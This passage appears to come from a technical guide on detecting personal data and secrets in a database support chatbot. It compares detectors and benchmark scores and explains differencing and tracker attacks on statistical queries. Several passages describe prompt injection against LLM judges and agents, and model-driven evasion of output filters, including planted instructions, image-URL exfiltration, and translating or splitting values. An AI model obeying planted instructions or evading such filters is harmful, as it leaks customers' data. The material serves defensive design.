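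### Language models as detectors and judges

A general language model can also find personal data if the prompt describes what to look for. Presidio (2026) supports this with models that run locally or through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The prompt can include rules that are hard to write as patterns, such as "mark a phone number unless it belongs to a business".

Using a generative model as the detector introduces new kinds of error. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that was supposed to return its findings as JSON. It labeled many payment card numbers as Social Security numbers, and for about 2.5% of the messy inputs it returned text that the software couldn't parse. If an application treats a parsing failure as "nothing found", it will let the whole text through, so it should instead hold the text back or use another detector.

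The language model can also judge only the doubtful cases that a detector needing less compute finds. Hsu and Berlin designed their small model to scan all traffic and pass a few candidates to checks that need more compute. OpenAI used a model as a judge when it reviewed a set of test data. Human reviewers checked 100 spans that Privacy Filter had found but the test's labels had left out, and the judge's decisions matched theirs on all of them. The decisions matched only 85% of the time on labeled items that the filter had missed.

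A judge that reads tickets is open to prompt injection, as is the guard that checks query results for planted instructions. The judge should therefore only be able to add hits or decide doubtful ones. A card number that passes the Luhn check and appears next to the word "card" should stay hidden whatever the judge answers.

### How Presidio combines the methods

Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* describes a set of recognizers that run over the same text. Each recognizer covers one or more types of data and can use patterns, a trained model or both. For each item it finds, it returns the type, start and end positions, and a confidence score. A separate component then raises scores where context words appear, and the anonymizer replaces the items found.

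Suppose a customer writes this ticket:

> This is Ana Reyes. I paid with 4111 1111 1111 1111 and my password is bluebird. Call me on 212-555-5555.

The trained model should recognize the name, the pattern and checksum the card number, and the phone recognizer the last number. With the default settings, the chatbot's model would then receive:

> This is `<PERSON>`. I paid with `<CREDIT_CARD>` and my password is bluebird. Call me on `<PHONE_NUMBER>`.

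The password remains because Presidio has no built-in types for passwords or API keys. A developer would have to add a recognizer for them.

Recognizers can disagree about the same text, and Microsoft's Presidio resolves these conflicts with rules that favor hiding too much over hiding too little. According to *Presidio Anonymizer*, if two hits cover exactly the same characters, the one with the higher score wins. If one hit contains the other, the longer one wins even with a lower score, so "Inigo Montoya" as a full name beats "Inigo" as a first name. If they only partly overlap, Presidio replaces both.

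Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend a broader combination that runs pattern matching, a trained model and a language model in parallel and merges their results, so that an item goes undetected only if all three miss it. They didn't test this combination, and it would also raise more false alarms than any one method alone, because each of the three could cause them.

### Credentials: known formats and randomness

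Many companies give their keys a recognizable prefix. Netwrix's *Built-in Patterns* identifies Google Cloud API keys by the prefix `AIza`, private keys by their standard header line, and database connection strings by the password field inside them. Such patterns rarely match ordinary text. The support company issues the tokens in `api_tokens`, so it can give them a distinctive prefix too. It can also store a keyed digest of each token and compare it with digests of the long strings in a reply, which would identify its own tokens by exact match.

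For keys without a known format, scanners measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c, and the sum covers every distinct character. In "bluebird", b makes up two of the eight characters and six other letters appear once each, so the entropy is 6 × (1/8 × 3) + (2/8 × 2) = 2.75 bits per character.

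Entropy can't distinguish a short password from an ordinary word, because any eight characters with no repeats score 3 bits per character, the maximum for that length. It works better on long strings. A random key of 40 letters and digits usually scores a little under 5 bits, compared with about 4 for ordinary English. Hexadecimal keys use only sixteen different characters, so they can't exceed 4 bits and need a lower threshold.

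A high-entropy string looks random but may not be secret, since file fingerprints and session numbers also look random. Leon recalls in *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets* that in 2019 the best scanners combined entropy with a few patterns, and that false alarms vastly outnumbered real keys in large organizations.

Trained filters also use the surrounding text. OpenAI trained Privacy Filter partly to tell real secrets from fake ones in software code, and its secret category can cover a password like "bluebird" if the sentence makes clear what it is. OpenAI says the filter can miss new key formats, tokens specific to one project, and secrets split across several parts of a program, and that it can wrongly hide random-looking strings and sample keys.

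Current tools for detecting credentials include the open-source TruffleHog and gitleaks, and GitHub's secret scanning for repositories. They mostly scan code and files, but developers can apply their detection patterns to query results and replies.

### Checking whether a key is live

A scanner can remove most doubt by checking with the company that issued a key whether it still works. Truffle Security's *Introducing TruffleHog v3* describes how TruffleHog uses an Amazon cloud key to call a function that returns the identity of the key's owner. A successful response proves the key is live. Truffle Security says more than 700 of TruffleHog's detectors support such checks.

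GitHub users can ask to check whether a supported secret is valid, and GitHub sends the secret to its issuer and displays the result (GitHub, *About evaluating alerts*). GitHub's *Secret scanning adds validity checks for over 40 secret detectors* (2025) announced automatic checks for more types of key.

The results help people decide what to deal with first. pleno-dlp, a small open-source scanner, ranks a verified secret as critical, an unverified secret of a known type as high, and a string that only looks random as medium. A result of "unknown" means only that the check could not determine whether the secret is active. An inactive key also needs attention, because someone may have used it while it worked. GitHub's *Evaluating alerts* advises making sure that no unauthorized access has occurred.

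Live checks are riskier in a chatbot than in a company's own code:

- **The key may belong to somebody else.** A customer who pastes a key into a ticket hasn't agreed to let the support company log in with it, and the attempt may set off alarms at the issuer.
- **The key may go to the wrong company.** If the scanner misidentifies the type of key, it discloses the secret to a third party.
- **An attacker may choose the destination.** A database connection string includes the server's address, and a scanner that connects to any address it finds will contact a server named in a planted ticket. The scanner should call only a fixed list of issuers.

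The application can also hide anything that looks like a key immediately and leave the check to security staff, who can use the result to decide which keys to cancel first.

### What to do with a hit

| Response | What the reader gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block | an error instead of the reply | one false alarm costs the whole answer |
| Mask | the reply with the item removed or partly covered | the model and the reader can't use the value |
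| Replace with a reversible token | a placeholder that the application can turn back into the value | the application has to protect the link between the two |
| Ask a person | the reply after someone approves it | delay, and tired reviewers who approve everything |

Presidio's anonymizer can remove a detected item, mask some of its characters, replace it with a label, hash it or encrypt it. Masking all but the last four digits of a card number lets a support employee confirm which card a customer means without seeing the whole number.

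Reversible tokens preserve more of the chatbot's usefulness. The application replaces Ana Reyes's phone number with a placeholder such as `PHONE_1` before the model reads the ticket. The model can write "call the customer on PHONE_1", and the application restores the number when it shows the reply to an employee. A planted instruction can then make the model send out only the placeholder. Presidio supports this by encrypting values and decrypting them later, and LangChain's *data_anonymizer* includes a version that keeps a mapping between placeholders and original values.

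This protection fails if the application restores values everywhere. If the model puts `PHONE_1` in an image address and the application restores the number before the browser loads the image, the attacker receives the number. The application should therefore restore values only in plain text shown to someone with permission to see them, and never in web addresses or tool calls.

GitHub blocks uploads of code that contains a secret until the contributor removes the secret or deliberately bypasses the protection, according to Microsoft's *What is secret scanning?*. Letting the contributor decide works because they already have the secret. In a customer chat, the user may be the attacker, so an employee would have to decide instead.

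An application can respond differently to different types of data, so labeling the type correctly matters as much as detecting the data. Hsu and Berlin give the example of a system that blocks tax numbers but only records phone numbers and lets them through. In their tests, one GLiNER model labeled a German customer's card number as a phone number, and such a system would have let it through.

*GLiNER2-PII* (2026) warns that aggressive masking also makes data less useful for support automation and search. If a detector mistakes order numbers for phone numbers and masks them, the chatbot can no longer tell staff which order a complaint concerns. A reasonable policy for the support application would be to block the company's own tokens, mask cards and passwords, and replace names and phone numbers with reversible tokens.

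### Streaming replies

Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a detector may recognize sensitive data only after most of it has been sent. For example, the Luhn check can't confirm a sixteen-digit card number until the last digit arrives, and by then the browser has already received the other fifteen. Anyone can calculate the last digit from those, because it is the check digit. Removing the number from the page afterwards doesn't help, since the user's computer already has it.

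The application can instead hold back the end of the text and release it only when it can't be part of an unfinished sensitive item. A simple version holds back one sentence at a time. Some items need a longer hold, such as a private key, which runs over many lines. The application should stop sending at the key's header line and wait for the key to end.

The context that identifies a value can also come after it. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on short sentences in which the clue came before the value ("This is my home landline number") or after it. The filter found 92% of phone numbers when the clue came first, 57% when it came after, and 32% when there was no clue. A streaming detector that classifies a value before the sentence ends may not have seen the clue.

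These delays are noticeable but short. Scanning the rows before the model reads them avoids most of the problem, because the reply contains few values that need hiding. Tool calls don't have this problem if the application waits for the complete call before running it.

### Why altered values escape

Presidio's patterns match characters rather than meaning, so they miss an e-mail address written with "at" and "dot" as words, which a person can still use. Zafar and Nowaczyk also found that Presidio missed phone numbers with extensions and card numbers with unusual spacing. People write this way in ordinary messages, so these failures don't require an attacker.

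In OpenAI's tests with altered formats, its trained model Privacy Filter found 98% of items whose separators were written as words or in brackets, but only 63% of those with extra or unusual spacing. Translation also causes problems, because a list of English context words doesn't help with a ticket in Turkish. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may perform worse on non-English text and non-Latin scripts.

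Normalization recovers some missed matches by converting text to a standard form before matching. The software can replace special versions of digits with ordinary ones, remove invisible characters, treat all kinds of spaces and dashes alike, and decode common encodings. It also has to record each character's original position so that it masks the right part of the original text.

Negi and Beshane tested normalization against Presidio on disguised data they generated themselves. Their system neutralized 83% of the altered numbers that both tools are meant to find, compared with 18% for Presidio, but it did worse than Presidio on everything else (15% against 24%). Normalization helps with the disguises its developer anticipated, but it can also cause false alarms, for example when removing spaces joins two harmless numbers into one that looks like a card number.

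An attacker who controls the model's instructions can ask for the data in a form that the detector doesn't cover, and no developer can list every form. For example, the model can translate a value, spell it out or spread it over several replies. Scanning replies is therefore more useful against accidental leaks than against a determined attacker.

A scan of the rows is harder to evade, because the data in customers' tickets is in its usual format. The attacker would have to make the query change the values before the scan, for example by encoding them or returning them in pieces. Fixed queries prevent this. A list of permitted functions, like Airflow's, makes it harder, but the list has to leave out ordinary text functions that some legitimate reports need, because they can split or rearrange values.

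## How detectors are scored: recall, precision and published results

A detector that scans tickets or a chatbot's replies can miss a phone number, or it can mistake an order number for one and hide it. Published scores measure these errors in different ways and on different texts. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, found 98% of the personal data in one test and 49% in another.

### Recall, precision and F-scores

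To score a detector, testers run it on text in which people or software have already marked the sensitive items, then compare its alarms with those labels. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive item | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN), a miss |
| Harmless text | false positive (FP), a false alarm | true negative (TN) |

Three rates follow from these counts:

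- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of sensitive items that the detector finds.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct.
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless texts that set off an alarm.

The F-score combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number:

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The value of β sets how much recall counts compared with precision. Suppose one detector has 90% precision and 60% recall, and another has 60% precision and 90% recall. With β = 1, which weighs precision and recall equally, both score 0.72. With β = 2, which favors recall, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.82. OpenAI measured both F1 and F2 when it chose settings for Privacy Filter.

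Misses usually matter more than false alarms in a filter against data leaks. A company can't take back a phone number that a stranger has read, while an employee who sees a masked order number can look it up elsewhere. But false alarms also do damage when they are common, because staff stop reading the warnings or a developer turns the detector off.

### How the matching rule changes the score

Consider this reply from the support chatbot:

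> Ana Reyes lives at 12 Elm Street, Springfield. Her number is 212-555-5555.

The labels mark a name, an address that includes the city, and a phone number. Suppose a detector reports "Ana Reyes" as a person, "12 Elm Street" as an address and the phone number as an account number. Its score depends on what the tester accepts as a match:

| What counts as correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
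| Exact position and right type | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Exact position, any type | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Any overlap, right type | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Any overlap, any type | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Each word, any type | 6 of 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Whole reply: does it contain personal data? | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The last rule is enough for scoring an application that blocks any reply containing personal data. An application that masks items should be scored by word, since "Springfield" would stay visible in this example. If an application blocks account numbers but lets phone numbers through, the detector also has to get the type right.

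Published scores vary just as much with how matches are counted. On *REDACT*, a multilingual benchmark by Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.512 when any overlap with the right type counted and 0.171 when positions had to match exactly. The benchmark labels a full name three times, once as a whole and once for each part, which may explain some of the gap. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) scored Presidio with and without a check on the type, and phone numbers had nearly perfect precision and recall when any type counted. Zafar and Nowaczyk accepted overlaps and warn that their results are therefore an upper limit on how well the tools would redact text.

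*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) is an extreme case. It merged ten public datasets and counted a detection as correct only if its position and type matched the label exactly. All eight systems it tested had an F1 below 0.14, and Presidio did best. About a quarter of the labeled items in the test were accounting terms from company filings, such as revenue, which detectors of personal data aren't meant to find. Presidio scored only 0.13 on email addresses, although it found at least 95% of the addresses in Zafar and Nowaczyk's tests. Most of that difference probably comes from how the merged labels mark boundaries and types, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how many addresses Presidio would miss.

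### Rare data and long lists

Suppose the support chatbot writes 10,000 replies, of which 100 contain personal data. A detector with 95% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate flags 95 of the 100 and misses 5. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless replies, which is 198. Precision is 95 / (95 + 198), or about 32%, so roughly two out of three alarms are wrong.

If half of the replies contained personal data, the same detector would raise 4,750 correct alarms and 100 false ones, for a precision of 98%. Benchmarks tend to resemble this second case. Records in *REDACT*, for example, contain 24 labeled items on average, far more than a typical support reply. Precision measured on a benchmark therefore doesn't apply to an application where sensitive data is rare, but a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic can.

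Hsu and Berlin ran four detectors on 100,000 real chatbot conversations and set each threshold so that any one category of data raised false alarms in at most 0.1% of them. In the example, a 0.1% rate would mean 10 false alarms and a precision of about 90%. But the limit applies to each category separately, and their detector has twelve. If the false alarms all fell on different replies, the total rate would be 1.2%, with 119 false alarms and a precision of 44%.

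A detector with high recall on single items can still miss some in a long list. Suppose a reply lists 50 email addresses and the detector catches each one with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that it catches them all is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. On average it misses one. To catch the whole list 99% of the time, the detector would need a recall of 99.98% on single addresses.

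Real errors are correlated. Addresses in one list usually share a format, so a detector tends to catch nearly all of them or miss many at once. At the same average recall, this raises the chance of catching every address above 36%, but it also raises the chance of a large leak. Masking the email column in the database avoids the problem.

### Recent tests on personal data

Five tests from 2026 cover the main kinds of detector. Vats and colleagues wrote new test data, as did Zafar and Nowaczyk, while Hsu and Berlin relabeled existing collections. OpenAI tested its own Privacy Filter, and Uppala (2026) evaluated the same model from outside the company in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*.

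| Test | Text | Languages | Source of the labels | Detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 47,728 invented examples | 6 | the dataset's own, partly corrected | Privacy Filter |
| Uppala | 32 datasets, including news and encyclopedia text | 14 | each dataset's own | Privacy Filter, Presidio, GLiNER, GPT-4o, XLM-RoBERTa |
| Vats and colleagues | 1,000 of 13,427 invented records | 25 | the model that wrote the text | Presidio, GLiNER, Privacy Filter, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
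| Hsu and Berlin | two invented collections, plus real chats for false alarms | 8 | GPT-5 Mini, following written definitions | their own, two GLiNER models, Privacy Filter |
| Zafar and Nowaczyk | 100 clean and 560 messy invented messages | mostly English | the templates that produced the text | spaCy, Presidio, Qwen2.5-3B |

OpenAI reports a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 94.0% on its own test, counted by token. The F1 score is 0.960 by token and 0.926 when scored on exact positions.

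Results differ widely by type of data. Hsu and Berlin compared recall at the 0.1% false-alarm limit on one of their two collections, AI4Privacy. A dash means they considered a detector's category too different to compare.

| Type | Hsu and Berlin's detector | NVIDIA's GLiNER-PII | GLiNER2-PII | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Phone number | 90.4% | 80.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
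| Credit card number | 97.6% | 68.5% | 56.8% | – |
| Passport number | 96.7% | – | 82.5% | – |
| US Social Security number | 92.3% | 49.4% | – | – |
| Tax number | 85.4% | 63.7% | 39.5% | – |

All four detectors find email addresses, which have a distinctive format. They differ most on long digit strings, where the detector has to use the surrounding sentence to tell a card number from a tax number. When the GLiNER models got one of these strings wrong, they had usually detected it but put it in the wrong category, so an application that hides everything detected would have exposed less than the table suggests.

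OpenAI's test of clues in short English sentences, described above for phone numbers, covered other types of data too:

| Type | Precision, clue first | Recall, clue first | Precision, no clue | Recall, no clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 98% | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Person's name | 91% | 99% | 78% | 89% |
| Account number | 89% | 100% | 75% | 80% |
| Phone number | 99% | 92% | 92% | 32% |
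| Postal address | 99% | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Password or key | 99% | 71% | 100% | 36% |

Privacy Filter missed more than half of the postal addresses even with a clue. A database answer often resembles the no-clue case because a bare list of values has no sentence around it. Passing in column names, which Presidio allows, can restore some of that context.

### Invented text and disputed labels

Testers use invented text because real tickets contain real people's data and because invented text is easy to label. Zafar and Nowaczyk filled templates with random names and numbers, so they knew where every item of personal data was. However, their 560 messy messages come from only 56 templates. Vats and colleagues had a model write each record together with a list of the items in it. Two people then checked 510 items and agreed with the labels for type and position 99.1% of the time.

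Vats and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how well detector rankings on their generated records predict rankings on real data. In their test, Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items, such as religion, health and dates of birth, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. They warn that generated text may state such facts more plainly than people do, which would inflate the language models' scores. Presidio also found just 7% of disguised items, but some of those items had already been replaced with a word like "REDACTED", so missing them leaks nothing.

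Labels in older collections are less reliable. OpenAI used a model to review its filter's apparent false alarms, and the model classified about 10,000 of them as real personal data that the test labels had missed. No longer counting these as errors raised precision from 94.0% to 96.8%. This correction can only help the score, because it doesn't cover items that both the filter and the labels missed.

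Hsu and Berlin found the opposite error in AI4Privacy. One sentence is a reminder to bring "your YV9022888", which is labeled a passport number although nothing in the sentence indicates a passport. In five categories, 59% to 86% of the labeled examples failed their stricter definition. Under the original labels, their detector's recall on Social Security numbers is 23.7% instead of 92.3%, for the same text and output.

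The new labels aren't neutral either. GPT-5 Mini produced them and also labeled the training data for Hsu and Berlin's detector, which gives that detector an advantage over the others. When Hsu and Berlin asked two other language models to judge a sample of the disputed cases, the models agreed with the new labels 68% and 72% of the time. Hsu and Berlin's detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and in 9 under the original ones, so the advantage doesn't explain the whole result.

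### The drop on unfamiliar text

A detector usually does worse on text unlike its training data. Uppala tested Privacy Filter without adjustment on several kinds of English text. GPT-4o, included as an example of a large general model, is now old.

| Text | Privacy Filter precision | Privacy Filter recall | Privacy Filter F1 | Presidio F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General invented examples | 86% | 85% | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.543 |
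| Customer support | 46% | 84% | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.420 |
| Financial documents | 64% | 49% | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.576 |
| Medical questions | 32% | 82% | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.702 |
| Legal questions | 31% | 81% | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.587 |

In customer support, the closest match to the support application, Privacy Filter maintained its recall, but more than half of its alarms were false. Some of the drop on medical and legal text comes from the labels in the SPY dataset, which mark only information about the person asking the question. A correctly detected name of a doctor or relative therefore counts as a false alarm. *GLiNER2-PII* also found low precision for Privacy Filter on legal and medical text, at 25% to 27%, with recall of 64% to 67%.

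Messy writing mainly lowers recall. When Zafar and Nowaczyk moved from clean messages to ones with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation, recall fell from 89% to 78% for Presidio and from 92% to 79% for the small language model Qwen, while precision hardly changed. Recall on messy text was lowest for locations, at 46% for Presidio and 47% for Qwen. Presidio still found every Social Security number, but Qwen's recall on credit cards dropped from 100% to 54%.

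Detectors can also flag numbers that aren't personal. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Presidio had a recall of 75% on tutoring chats but a precision of only 25%, because it mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. Several language models matched its recall with far fewer false alarms. Support tickets are full of prices, dates and order numbers, so they are likely to cause similar false alarms.

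Training on a few hundred local examples helps a great deal. OpenAI trained Privacy Filter on a tenth of SPY's training data and raised its F1 from 0.545 to 0.962. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, on 100 customer-support examples each in French, German and Spanish, and it reached an F1 of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for Privacy Filter without extra training. However, Uppala's description suggests that XLM-RoBERTa was scored more loosely, with credit for overlapping matches, while Privacy Filter had to find exact positions. In each experiment, the training and test examples came from the same synthetic dataset, so the gain on real tickets would probably be smaller.

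### Uneven recall across names and languages

An average score can hide a group of customers whose data the detector often misses. Hsu and Berlin compared languages using only examples that both sets of labels accepted, which removes most of the disagreement over definitions. Across three types of identifier, their own detector found at least 97% in the six European languages but about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. NVIDIA's GLiNER-PII found 41% in Hindi and 88% in Italian.

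OpenAI's tests show a smaller gap for Privacy Filter. When the clue came first, its recall was 96% in English and between 72% and 82% in eleven other languages. Precision was lowest in Korean, at 65%. On a set of longer examples, recall ranged from 80% in Hausa to 93% in Portuguese.

Uppala reports that the filter scored near zero on people's names in some scripts, with an F1 of 0.038 for Farsi and 0.027 for Ukrainian. The test used encyclopedic and news text, where many names belong to public figures. OpenAI trained the filter to mark private people, so it may be right to leave some of those names alone. That can't fully explain the low scores, because English scored 0.397 on the same kind of text. Still, the result is only weak evidence that the filter would miss a Ukrainian customer's name in a support ticket.

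Names also vary within one language. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) cites earlier research that found demographic bias in name recognition by many open-source and commercial tools. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter can miss uncommon names, initials and names that follow regional customs. However, *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data* found that a version of GPT-4o-mini trained for the task was consistently accurate across cultural backgrounds and genders. That study used educational text, so a support company would have to repeat the check with its own customers' names.

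### Few tests on replies or query results

Most published tests use documents or messages that a person might have written, and few use the text that a database assistant handles. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) is one of the few that score detectors on a model's output, including the reasoning it writes before an answer. It compares rules, a simple trained classifier, GLiNER and a language model as judge, and reports recall, risk-weighted F1 and delay. Hsu and Berlin measured false alarms on real chatbot conversations, but they measured recall on invented text.

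In *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025) ran the test closest to checking a query result. They labeled by hand whether each of the 2,061 columns in 66 real tables was sensitive. Presidio had 62% recall and 52% precision, and Google's commercial detector had 63% and 53%. Both tools treat every address as sensitive, including office addresses.

The method has two steps. A language model first classifies a column's type from its name and five of its values. It then uses the whole table, with five sample rows, to judge whether a column of that type is sensitive there. With the open model Qwen3 14B, the first step alone had a recall of 97% and a precision of 57%. Adding the second step lowered recall to 94% and raised precision to 73%.

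That pipeline took 1.62 seconds per column, or about 16 seconds for a result with ten columns processed one at a time. This is too slow for a chat, but a company could run it once on its stored tables and mask the columns it flags. Results from a model's query, with joined or renamed columns, would be harder to judge than a stored table, and the study didn't test such results.

Two other studies searched stored data. *Scalable PII Discovery in Mobile App Databases via Hypothesis-Driven Search* (2026) looked for 3,751 known items in the databases of phone apps and found 96.1% of the phone numbers and 86.7% of the email addresses. Its precision on postal addresses was 50%, but there were only twelve of them. *Making Databases Searchable with Deep Context* (2026) reports that Tursio, a database search product, found sensitive columns with 95% recall and 91% precision in its developers' own evaluation.

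### Results for credentials

Developers of secret scanners long had no public dataset to test them on. *SecretBench* (Basak, Neil and colleagues, 2023) provided one, with 97,479 strings that looked like secrets, collected from 818 public GitHub repositories and each checked by hand. Of these, 15,084 (15%) were real secrets.

*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) ran nine scanners on this data. GitHub's scanner had 75% precision but only 6% recall, probably because it reported mainly keys with a known format and few ordinary passwords. *AssetHarvester* (2024) took 2,114 database credentials from SecretBench and identified the database that each one protects, which SecretBench doesn't record. The tool finds these pairs by analyzing program code, so it can't be used on a chatbot's reply, which contains no program to analyze.

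More recent work uses language models to decide which candidates are real. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and Sohan (2025) tested models on data from the same 818 repositories. Further training on examples improved every model, and they conclude that trained models, including small ones that a company can run itself, greatly reduce false alarms. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) instead uses a language model to turn each candidate into a list of numbers, then trains a separate classifier on those numbers.

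This kind of filter can remove false alarms but can't recover a secret that the first scan missed. If the patterns catch 80% of the secrets and the model keeps 95% of those, overall recall is 76%. The patterns should therefore be broad, since the model will remove most of the extra candidates.

Privacy Filter searches the text directly. Counting tokens, it had a recall of 96.5% and a precision of 74.7% on CredData, a collection of program code with labeled credentials. Its F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.617 when scored on exact positions, so it often found only part of a secret or marked too much. On OpenAI's short sentences, which resemble a support ticket more than code does, the filter found 71% of passwords and keys when the clue came before the secret and 42% when it came after. The result for code is therefore not a reliable guide to how well the filter finds a password that a customer types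 into a message.

### Why true recall is hard to know

Measuring recall requires a count of everything the detector missed, and nobody has that count for real data. Basak and colleagues gathered their candidates with 761 search patterns, so a secret that matched none of them isn't in SecretBench. If the repositories contain 20,000 secrets and a scanner finds 10,000 of the 15,084 in the dataset and none of the others, its measured recall is 66% but its true recall is 50%. The error favors scanners whose patterns are similar to those 761.

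A company that checks its own chatbot has the same difficulty. In the example with 10,000 replies, the detector misses 5 and leaves 9,707 unflagged. A random sample of 500 unflagged replies will contain 0.26 misses on average, so a reviewer who reads them may conclude that there are none. Reading only the flagged replies gives a good estimate of precision but no information about recall.

Two methods give a rough estimate of recall. Testers can plant known items in realistic messages and count how many the detector finds, which measures recall for the kinds of item they thought of. They can also run a second, different detector. If it finds 60 real keys and the first detector also found 48 of them, the first detector's recall is about 80%. This assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes, but detectors often miss the same difficult items, so the true figure is probably lower.

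Small samples add uncertainty to recall estimates. A detector that finds 95 of 100 labeled items could have a true recall from about 89% to 98%, and the range is wider for each type or language because it has fewer items.

### Choosing a threshold

If a detector's score is the actual probability p that an item is sensitive, the right threshold depends on the harm from a miss, M, and the harm from a false alarm, A. Hiding the item causes less expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, which means p > A / (A + M). If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the application should hide anything with a probability above about 2%.

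Many scores aren't probabilities. Presidio, for instance, raises a score by a fixed amount when a context word appears. Developers can instead try several thresholds on a labeled sample of their own traffic and add up the harm from errors at each one. The table shows this calculation for 10,000 replies, 100 of them with personal data, using invented recall and false-alarm rates. Harm is in units of one false alarm.

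| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 20 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 1 | 495 | 500 | 515 | **595** |
| Medium | 95% | 2% | 5 | 198 | 223 | **298** | 698 |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 20 | 10 | **110** | 410 | 2,010 |

The best threshold depends on how much harm a miss would do, so one setting won't suit every type of data. An exposed password may let someone into an account, while a first name on its own often reveals little. False alarms from a low threshold do little harm if the application replaces flagged text with reversible tokens, but they are disruptive if each one blocks a whole reply.

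Hsu and Berlin's approach suits a company that can't put a price on a leak. It sets a limit on false alarms that staff can tolerate and uses the lowest threshold that stays within it. Their 0.1% limit comes from general chatbot conversations, and they note that other traffic may need recalibration. The support company would have to run the same procedure on its own replies, and repeat it when the chatbot starts answering new kinds of questions.

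## Permitted queries that reveal protected values

Even a PII detector with perfect recall misses a leak in which no single reply contains anything sensitive. Each query reads only permitted tables and returns a count or a total, and someone can then subtract one answer from another outside the system to get the protected value.

Wang and colleagues give an example from a tax database. An analyst may ask for totals but may not see any taxpayer's record, and the region North has only one taxpayer. With invented figures, two questions are enough:

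| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Total tax paid in all regions | 48,250,000 |
| Total tax paid in all regions except North | 48,187,400 |

The difference, 62,600, is what the one taxpayer in North paid. Security researchers call this a differencing attack. A table guard approves both queries because they read a permitted table, and the database runs them because the analyst's login is allowed to compute totals. A PII detector flags neither result because neither total identifies anyone.

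An analyst can learn from a permitted count that North has one taxpayer, but the person's name has to come from another source, such as local knowledge. Dwork and Naor (2010) argue in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that a rigorous definition of privacy has to account for such outside information.

### Why refusing small groups fails

Database researchers studied this problem in the 1970s. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning distinguish access controls, which regulate what a user may read, from inference controls, which stop people from deducing confidential values by combining answers. *Secure Databases* (1979) explains that access controls can't also prevent such deductions because they have "no notion of a history of information already given out".

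The obvious inference control is to refuse any total over fewer than k people. The database must also refuse totals over more than n − k of its n people, because subtracting such a total from the total for everyone gives the total for the small group left out. With both limits, the database would refuse the two tax questions.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that an attacker can get around both limits. Their example is a table of 12 university employees with k = 2, so the database answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. The attacker wants the salary of Dodd, the only female professor of computer science. The total for "female computer science professors" covers one person, so the database refuses it. But it answers these:

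| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| All women except computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |

Dodd therefore earns $15,000. The extra women act as padding that brings both groups above the minimum, and the subtraction removes them again.

This attack needs different padding for each victim. Denning and colleagues also found a version, the general tracker, in which one group serves as padding for everybody. With men as the padding, it works like this:

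1. Ask for the total salary of all men ($104,000) and of everyone who isn't a man ($90,000). Together they give the total for all employees, $194,000.
2. Ask for the total of everyone who is a man or a female computer science professor. The answer is $119,000.
3. Ask for the total of everyone who is not a man or is a female computer science professor. The answer is $90,000.
4. Add the answers from steps 2 and 3 and subtract $194,000. The result is $15,000.

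Steps 2 and 3 together count Dodd twice and every other employee once, so subtracting the total for all employees leaves Dodd's salary. Any group of 2k to n − 2k people, here 4 to 8, can serve as padding.

A general tracker can't exist if k is more than a quarter of n. But with 1,000 customers, the database would have to refuse every total covering 250 or fewer people. *The Tracker* notes that a database can be insecure even without a general tracker, and concludes that strict size limits make the database useless for statistics without protecting its records.

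These queries need oddly defined groups, such as "men or female computer science professors". A traditional reporting page with a few menus might not allow such groups, but a text-to-SQL assistant lets users describe them in plain language.

### Eight weaknesses and 3,075 tests

An SQL agent can also plan such a series of queries itself. *Data Agents Under Attack*, the June 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, tested this along with many other attacks on agents that analyze data, including the planted SQL, forged access rights and long sessions described earlier. It identifies eight weaknesses:

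| Weakness | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Implicit trust | when two sources conflict, the agent has no rule for choosing between them |
| Unverified sources | the agent treats planted text as genuine |
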